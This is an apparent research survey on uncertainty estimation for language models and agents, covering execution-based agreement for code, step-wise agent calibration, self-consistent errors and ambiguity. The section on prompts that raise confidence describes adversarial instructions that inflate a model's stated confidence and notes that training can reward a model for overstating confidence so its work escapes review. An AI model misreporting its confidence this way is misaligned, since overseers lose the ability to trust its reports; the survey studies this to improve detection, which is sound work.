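Running programs is a better way to judge whether they agree than comparing their code. Programs that look different can do the same thing. For example, one might find the largest number in a list with a loop, and another by sorting the list and taking the last item. Programs that look alike can also behave differently, since changing one ">" to "<" can turn a program that finds the maximum into one that finds the minimum.

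Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Code-MUE*, do this with text outputs alone:

1. Sample N programs for the same task.
2. Prepare up to 20 test inputs. Half are edge cases, such as zero or an empty list, and a language model suggests the rest. Nobody needs to know the correct outputs.
3. Run every program on every input in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage.
4. For each pair of programs, calculate the share of inputs on which they return the same value or the same type of error.
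5. Put these shares in a matrix W and calculate

$$U = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i,$$

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of W/N. If ten programs fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 that never behave alike, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. U is then 0.898/2.303, or 0.39, which is semantic entropy divided by its maximum.

The table gives AUROC for GPT-4.1 mini with 100 programs per task.

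| Task | Comparing behavior | Comparing wording | Comparing embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating between programming languages (CodeNet) | 0.906 | 0.376 | 0.385 |
| Completing functions (HumanEval) | 0.841 | 0.414 | 0.590 |
| Writing short programs (MBPP) | 0.900 | 0.629 | 0.584 |
| Fixing bugs (QuixBugs, 40 tasks) | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.667 |

Comparing behavior had the best AUROC in 26 of 32 combinations of model and task. However, this AUROC measures how well the score separates tasks the model solved at least once in 100 attempts from tasks it never solved. A developer usually wants to know whether a particular program is right, which may be harder to predict.

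The method also needs more samples than are needed for short answers. In a test of sample size, AUROC was 0.635 with five programs, 0.765 with 25 and 0.782 with 100. Running the programs took less than 1% of the total time, so extra test inputs add little time. Increasing the number of inputs from four to 20 raised AUROC from 0.681 to 0.782.

Programs can behave alike and still all be wrong. In one task, programs had to return the even digits between two numbers, but DeepSeek-Coder's programs consistently returned even integers such as 10 and 12. Uncertainty was only 0.05, although every program was wrong. On a counting task, uncertainty was high because programs with correct but very slow logic timed out, and the method treats timeouts as disagreement.

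*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation because it needs only one program. The model writes its own tests, including the expected outputs, and the uncertainty score is the share of tests that the program fails, so failing three out of ten gives a score of 0.3. But a model that has misread "even digits" may make the same mistake in its tests. Tests written by someone who knows the requirements are better evidence, so a developer who has them should run them first.

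Token probabilities would not solve the problem either. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) finds that incorrect programs often have token-level confidence similar to that of correct ones.

A model's internal activations seem to be more informative. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained small classifiers on the activations of open-weight models. In the best setting, the classifiers predicted whether programs were correct with an AUROC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. When a program was known to be wrong, the three lines ranked most suspicious included a faulty one 81% of the time. Finding faulty lines was much harder when the set also included correct programs, and performance often fell on realistic software projects. API users can't use this method because it requires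 access to the model's activations.

### What changes with agents

An agent's actions build on one another, so early errors can spread. An agent that looks up the wrong patent will calculate the wrong expiry date and may then send that date to a client.

Repeated sampling is also harder for agents, because carrying out an action ten times could send ten emails. A developer can instead sample ten proposed actions without executing them, but must then decide which ones are equivalent. For example, two different database queries may return the same records, and the results of either may change within an hour.

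A step can also be sensible even when the task fails. For example, searching a patent register is reasonable even if the register turns out to be out of date. Grades for individual steps are therefore not enough for judging a confidence score for the whole task.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, classify 120 papers by the source of uncertainty, the method used, and the stage of the agent's work, such as planning, retrieval or memory. They distinguish five sources, which call for different responses:

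| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity or chance | The instruction has several valid readings | Ask the user |
| Missing knowledge | The model lacks a required fact | Look it up or hand over the task |
| Tools and environment | Search results contradict each other | Check another source or repeat the query |
| Accumulated errors | An early misreading affects later steps | Replan or go back |
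| Other agents | Several agents share the same mistake | Weigh their claims and keep dissenting views |

The methods fall into eight families. Five, including stated confidence and sampling, come from work on single answers. The other three are combining step scores into a score for the whole run, deciding when to abstain or hand over, and using uncertainty in training. The most common combination of method and task was sampling for retrieval, with 18 papers. Only one paper studied stated confidence for tool use, and none studied it for planning, although it takes little computation.

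### From single steps to the whole task

If an agent takes 20 independent steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

Independence usually fails because the steps share a model, a plan and a history. One misread instruction can spoil many of them. If all the failures fell in the same 2% of runs, 98% of runs would have no failed step. If no run ever had more than one failure, only 60% would have none. The success rates of the individual steps can't show where in this range an agent falls. The exact calculation multiplies conditional probabilities:

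$$P(\text{all steps succeed}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{step } t \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{all earlier steps succeeded}).$$

Lin, Lan and colleagues measured the difference on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a task. They counted a step as failed if it moved the agent further from its goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the steps' separate success rates predicted that 49% of runs would have no failure in the first 20 steps. In fact 62% had none, because failures tended to occur in the same runs. An agent can also recover from a failed step, or run out of steps without making one, so neither figure is the chance of completing the task.

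Multiplying the confidence that an agent states at each step adds another error, because overconfidence compounds. If the agent states 98% at each step but succeeds 95% of the time, the product for 20 independent steps is 67%, while the actual chance that all of them succeed is 36%. In a test with chains of four questions, this overconfidence had about ten times as much effect as the dependence between steps.

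### Testing an agent's confidence

It is simpler to ask the agent at each step how likely it is to complete the whole task. Lin, Lan and colleagues propose a protocol for testing these forecasts:

1. Record the forecast at every step, and whether the run eventually succeeded.
2. Calculate ECE over all the forecasts. They call this trajectory-checkpoint ECE.
3. For each step number, subtract the observed success rate from the mean forecast, and keep the sign. A positive gap means overconfidence.
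4. Report the Brier score and AUROC as well.
5. Compare the forecasts with a baseline that uses only the step number. The baseline must not use the run's final length, which nobody knows while the agent is working.
6. For confidence intervals, resample whole runs, because all the forecasts in a run share one outcome. Refit any correction or baseline on each resample.

They applied it to ALFWorld and to HotpotQA, where agents had up to six steps to search for an answer. The gaps are in percentage points.

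| Model and task | Runs that succeeded | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30 | +83 |

All four agents were most overconfident late in a run, though Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 forecasts. This is probably because easy tasks finish early, so most of the runs still going will fail. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77% of the runs that took three steps, but in only 13% of those that reached the sixth. Its forecasts did not fall enough to reflect this.

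An average over all steps can hide poor calibration at late steps. Isotonic regression cut Qwen2.5-32B's overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the gaps at late steps almost unchanged. Developers should therefore check calibration separately for early and late steps.

On ALFWorld, the step number alone was a better warning than the agent's forecast. Its AUROC was 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 for Llama, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for the forecasts, which made Llama's forecasts worse than guessing. For Gemini on HotpotQA, the forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did, so each application needs its own comparison. The evidence from long runs comes only from small open models, and stronger agents may forecast better.

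### Deciding when to intervene

The same risk can call for different actions. Lin, Lan and colleagues use the intervention advantage, which is the expected benefit of stepping in compared with letting the agent continue:

$$A = E[U \mid \text{intervene}] - E[U \mid \text{continue}],$$

where U is the value of the outcome, including the cost of intervening. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a $5 review would catch any error. If the agent is about to open a file and a wrong choice costs $1, the review has an advantage of $0.10 − $5, or −$4.90. If it is about to send an email and a mistake would cost $500, the advantage is $50 − $5, or $45.

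Low stated confidence is a poor trigger for such reviews. In the ALFWorld runs with a failed step, the first failure came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth for Llama. Both agents' stated confidence in that action averaged about 85%. They got back to where they had been in about 60% of these runs, but at most one in ten went on to succeed, largely because undoing the damage used up the remaining steps. A developer should therefore require approval for any irreversible action that could do serious harm, however confident the agent is.

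## Errors that outputs do not reveal

An agent can have high confidence in the action that makes its run fail, and a chatbot can give the same wrong date every time. In both cases, the outputs look much as they would if the model were right. Better methods of counting or comparing samples can't reveal these errors, because the samples don't contain the information needed to detect them.

### What samples from one model leave open

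In the earlier example, the two members of an ensemble are 99% sure of opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. The ensemble's mutual information is 0.637 nats, which clearly indicates disagreement. A user who can query only the first member will usually see no sign of this disagreement, because ten samples will all be "yes" about 90% of the time. The user would see the same thing if the second member agreed with the first and mutual information were zero.

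The general argument is short. If the first member has weights w₁, the probability of any k sampled answers to a question x is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_k \mid x, w_1) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(y_i \mid x, w_1).$$

This formula doesn't include the second member's weights, so no score calculated from the samples can depend on what the second member would answer. With unlimited samples, the user learns that the first member gives "yes" a probability of 99%, but the ensemble's mutual information could still be anything from 0 to 0.665 nats, depending on the second member. Rewording the question doesn't remove this limit, because the new answers also come from w₁.

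The spread of the samples can still be evidence of ignorance. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, work out how far this evidence goes. They define epistemic uncertainty by comparing the model with the truth, instead of with other weights:

$$\text{CE}(p^*, p) = H(p^*) + \text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p).$$

Here p is the model's distribution over answers and p* is the true one. The cross-entropy on the left is the total uncertainty. The entropy of p* is the aleatoric part, and the KL divergence, which measures how far p is from p*, is the epistemic part. If only one answer is right, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is −ln p(right answer). Spread and agreement then support different conclusions:

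- **Spread guarantees some epistemic uncertainty.** In the patent example, no year has a probability above 0.6, so the epistemic part is at least −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats, whichever year is right.
- **Agreement only makes low epistemic uncertainty likely.** If the model gives one answer a probability of 99%, the epistemic part is 0.01 nats if that answer is right and at least 4.6 if it is wrong. Suppose the model is this confident on 80% of questions and its average loss (the mean of −ln p for the right answers) is 0.5 nats. Then at most 0.5/(0.8 × 4.6), or 14%, of its confident answers can be wrong.

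Calculating the average loss requires knowing the right answers, so the assurance from agreement depends on labels. That assurance applies to the confident answers as a group and doesn't show which of them are wrong.

### Errors that every sample repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 samples all have the same meaning as the wrong answer the model gives at temperature zero. It counts these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

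The share of errors that sampling misses can therefore grow as a model improves. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 5 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, and a larger one makes 10 inconsistent and 5 self-consistent errors. The self-consistent share rises from 14% to 33%, even though total errors fall from 35 to 15.

The next table gives AUROC for each kind of error, averaged over four models and both sets of questions from the published results.

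| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same classifier combined with one trained on a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition, since a self-consistent error has almost no entropy. The finding that every other method also did worse on these errors is more informative. Given the AUROCs in the first row, semantic entropy would have an AUROC of about 0.82 on the small model in the example and 0.74 on the larger one. The same score could therefore detect errors less well after a developer upgrades to a better model.

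Estimates of how common these errors are vary widely. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered questions about passages, all ten samples were identical for about 12% of its wrong answers. *HACK* (2025) looked only at errors on questions where the model knew the right answer, and found that 9% to 43% of those errors came with high certainty.

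*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher shares. All the samples fell into one meaning group for 39% of the errors on AmbigQA and 99% of those on a set of synthetic financial summaries. The 99% figure is probably due largely to grouping by embeddings, because two summaries that differ in one name or amount have similar embeddings and can land in the same group. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.492 on these summaries, while a measure that used the same similarities without forming groups reached 0.750, so the grouping had hidden variation in the answers. For GPT-4.1 mini, however, the ungrouped measure scored only 0.468. Before concluding that a model repeats its errors, a developer should compare the names and figures in its answers directly.

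Rewording the prompt exposes only some errors. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) finds that most errors on TruthfulQA, a question set built around common misconceptions, persist across wordings, while errors on a medical set look much more like guesses. On TruthfulQA, four detection scores, including SelfCheckGPT, were significantly related to whether the model's answers were consistent, but none was significantly related to whether they were correct. Two of the four came close to significance, so this is only weak evidence that the scores carry no information about correctness.

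Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude that most uncertainty methods for language models are a form of clustering, which can show how tightly answers group together but not whether they are true. One objection is that an uncertainty score should measure the model's confidence, so high confidence in a false answer is a fault of the model, not the score. Chen, Da and colleagues accept that such a score is useful for research, but reply that users need to know which answers are wrong, and that researchers who report AUROC already judge scores by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. They also show that the methods disagree about which questions are most uncertain. On a set of science questions, only about a quarter of the most uncertain tenth by semantic entropy was also in the most uncertain tenth by the eigenvalue measure, compared with a tenth expected by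 chance.

Long texts add another kind of repeated error, because a false claim becomes part of the context for the next one. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run, and these follow-on claims were almost four times as common. A reader who finds one false claim should therefore check the next few, even if they have low uncertainty scores. Accuracy fell more steeply within a response in larger models, but on one benchmark the share of supported claims still rose from 37% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The paper's broader claim that bigger models are less reliable is therefore misleading.

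### Questions with several right answers

Variation among a model's answers can also be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Asked for one component of the fire triangle, a model that can list all three could answer heat, fuel or oxygen. If its answers are split evenly among them, the entropy is 1.10 nats, higher than the 0.898 nats in the patent example, even though every answer is right. Clarifying the question can't reduce this entropy, because the question is already clear.

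Tomov and colleagues prove that a model's own distribution can't show whether its spread comes from ignorance. Suppose a model gives two answers equal probability. Its epistemic uncertainty is zero if both are right and equally common, because its distribution then matches the truth, but ln 2 (0.693 nats) if only one is right. With K possible answers, the true distribution could always be the same as the model's, which would make epistemic uncertainty zero. The truth could also be the single answer to which the model gives the lowest probability. That probability is at most 1/K, so epistemic uncertainty would be at least ln K.

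To measure the effect, the researchers needed questions with known answer distributions. They estimated these distributions by counting how often Wikipedia supports each answer to 468 questions from MAQA, a set of questions with several right answers, and 2,553 from AmbigQA. For a question asking for one princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives 67% and 33%.

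The table shows how often each score ranked two questions correctly by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. It covers the chat versions of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The first two rows average over the models, and the third measures how much the models disagree.

| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
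| Network trained on activations | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Mutual information between the three models | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Ambiguity also makes an ensemble's uncertainty estimate unreliable. If three members each put all their probability on a different component of the fire triangle, mutual information is at its maximum, even though their average is close to the true distribution.

However, these figures overstate the problem for a user who needs only one valid answer. A model that always answers "Anna" is never wrong, but this test assigns it very high epistemic uncertainty because the model never answers "Elsa". The true distributions are also estimates, because Wikipedia's counts may not be the right standard. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) avoids this second problem by testing models against probabilities that are known exactly.

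Studies that grade answers as right or wrong also find that uncertainty scores perform worse when questions are ambiguous or have several right answers, but the loss depends on the kind of question. *MAQA* (2024) reports that having several right answers lowered AUROC much more on its own general-knowledge questions than on AmbigQA. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) found that uncertainty scores predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. Giving an error predictor information about which questions were ambiguous raised the prediction rejection ratio by more than 0.10 for some scores. This helped even on TriviaQA, where about 16% of the questions are ambiguous.

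The spread of a model's answers can't show whether a question is ambiguous. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, semantic entropy identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 on AmbigQA and 0.56 on TriviaQA. A developer has to judge ambiguity from the question itself, for example by generating clarifications or asking a second model whether several answers would be acceptable.

### How training and reasoning change the spread

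The spread of a model's answers also depends on how its developer trained it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and compared the largest group's share of the answers with its accuracy. They ran more than 650 such tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated at every size when they answered in a phrase or a sentence.

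Their explanation is that pretraining rewards this kind of calibration indirectly. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average loss, counting only whether the leading answer is right, is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696.$$

Lowering the probability to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673, so pretraining should produce this improvement if it is easy to learn. It is easy to learn only if the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it writes the first word. The researchers tested this by training small adapters to predict that distribution from the question alone. On school mathematics problems, the models whose adapters predicted the distribution best were also the best calibrated.

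Post-training often rewards correct answers instead of accurate probabilities. If the three years in the patent example are right with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a model that samples them in those proportions is right 46% of the time, while one that always answers 1998 is right 60% of the time. Rewarding correct answers therefore favors the model that always answers 1998, and its ten samples all agree even though the evidence for 1998 is no stronger. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models were typically overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, fine-tuning on example answers harmed calibration only a little, but later training with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor the preferred one of two answers, harmed it much more.

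If post-training makes samples unanimous for both a 60% answer and a 95% answer, recalibration can't restore their ranking. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* proposes to reverse this effect by training models to vary their answers when they are uncertain, which requires the ability to change the weights.

Long reasoning can cause the opposite error. On school mathematics, models that reasoned first were often underconfident because many individual chains went wrong in different ways, which reduced the share of the most common final answer even though it was almost always right. On harder competition problems, post-trained models that reasoned were overconfident. An answer with a self-consistency of 0.7 can therefore be almost certainly right on one kind of problem and much less likely to be right on another. These tests don't cover the strongest reasoning models of 2026, so developers need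 graded answers from the model and reasoning setting they use.

### Prompts that raise confidence

A model's stated confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding cues about attitude to a prompt consistently raised models' stated confidence, which also became less closely related to their internal probabilities. Instructing the models to report a number that matched those probabilities made no significant difference.

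More direct instructions have larger effects. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested 12, such as telling the model to be 25% confident or to be overconfident. Models generally complied, though not for every question. Neutral changes to the prompt also affect stated confidence. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence had a stability score of 0.986 when the researchers reworded the request for an answer, but only 0.913 when they reworded the request for a confidence.

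When a second call asks for the confidence, the answer is already fixed, so a prompt that raises the stated confidence can't have raised accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* shows that stated confidence can also be changed separately from the answer inside the model. Adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the activations while the model was only stating a confidence, not solving the problem, moved the stated number up or down roughly in proportion.

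High stated confidence is evidence that an answer is right only if the model states it less often for wrong answers than for right ones. Suppose a model states at least 95% confidence for 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Stated confidence of at least 95% then triples the odds that an answer is right. If the model states at least 95% for 90% of its wrong answers as well, the odds don't change. This matters most when a model is rewarded for stating high confidence.

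Training can push a model to overstate its confidence without anyone intending it. For example, if low-confidence work goes to a reviewer and training rewards finished work, stating high confidence earns more reward. Good calibration in a test is then weak evidence of good calibration in real use, unless overstating confidence would have brought the same advantage in the test. Sampling several answers avoids relying on the model's stated confidence, but a model that has learned to favor one answer can give it every time.

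### What can expose these errors

A second model can expose errors that the first one repeats. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time, according to Tan and colleagues. This is compatible with the earlier finding that two models give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, which covers only multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. The other 90.4% includes cases where Llama gave inconsistent answers or made a different mistake, as well as cases where it was right, so a disagreement is a reason to check the answer but doesn't show which model is correct.

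The second model's activations can also help detect errors in the target model's answers. Tan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B's science answers to other open models and trained classifiers on those models' activations. The classifier trained on Llama 3.1 70B's activations had an AUROC of 0.874 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.825 for one trained on Qwen's own activations. Classifiers trained on the activations of 3-billion-parameter models reached about 0.81. This method needs only text from the target model, so a developer with labeled answers can use it on a hosted model.

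Retrieved evidence can expose an error that every model shares. Chen, Da and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into claims and checking each one against search results or databases, or with a proof checker for logic. A patent register, for example, would show that 1998 is wrong. But the register can be out of date, and software can look up the wrong patent. The model can also misread what it finds. In Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6 Sol made confident errors even when it had only relevant documents to search.

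Executable checks are stronger because they don't depend on a model's judgment. A proof checker or a well-designed set of tests can reject an incorrect program even if the model writes it the same way every time. But these checks cover only what someone has specified, and most questions about history, law or medicine have no such check.

Labeled audits work for any subject in which a person can grade the answers. The audit has to include answers that look certain, because a reviewer who sees only doubtful ones will miss self-consistent errors. If a developer grades 300 randomly chosen unanimous answers and finds 12 errors, the error rate among unanimous answers is probably between 2% and 7%. This estimate helps the developer decide whether the application can rely on unanimity, but it doesn't show which future unanimous answers will be wrong.

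Chen, Da and colleagues want researchers to report how many errors a score catches when it falsely flags fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. This is a sensible standard for high-risk uses, but a test with 1,000 or fewer correct answers can't allow a single false alarm.

Providers could also release more information. Pawar and colleagues found that log probabilities help to a limited extent. They used TopK, a score that combines the entropy of the candidate tokens with the variation in average log probability across samples. For GPT-5.4, TopK had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.81 on seven sets of questions, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 for semantic entropy. The API returned only one candidate per token, so the entropy term was zero. On finance and law questions, using three candidates instead of one raised TopK's AUROC from 0.621 to 0.721.

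Among questions whose samples formed one group, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers had a lower TopK score than the typical right answer. A score with no information would give about 50%, so TopK ranged from clearly useful to useless. Log probabilities describe the model's output distribution more precisely than ten samples can, but they can't show how the model would answer with different weights.

Internal activations provide more information about uncertainty than outputs do. Liu and colleagues compared the entropy from ordinary sampling with that from adding noise to a small Llama model's activations. The correlation was only 0.58, so adding noise revealed instability that sampling missed. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to predict where a much larger model would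 be more confident. Greater confidence in the larger model suggests that the smaller one lacks knowledge that other models have. Activations did not solve the problem of questions with several right answers, as the near-chance results on MAQA show.

A provider could calculate scores like these and return one with each answer, without publishing weights or activations. Users would still need their own graded answers, including unanimous ones, to find out how often a high score is wrong.
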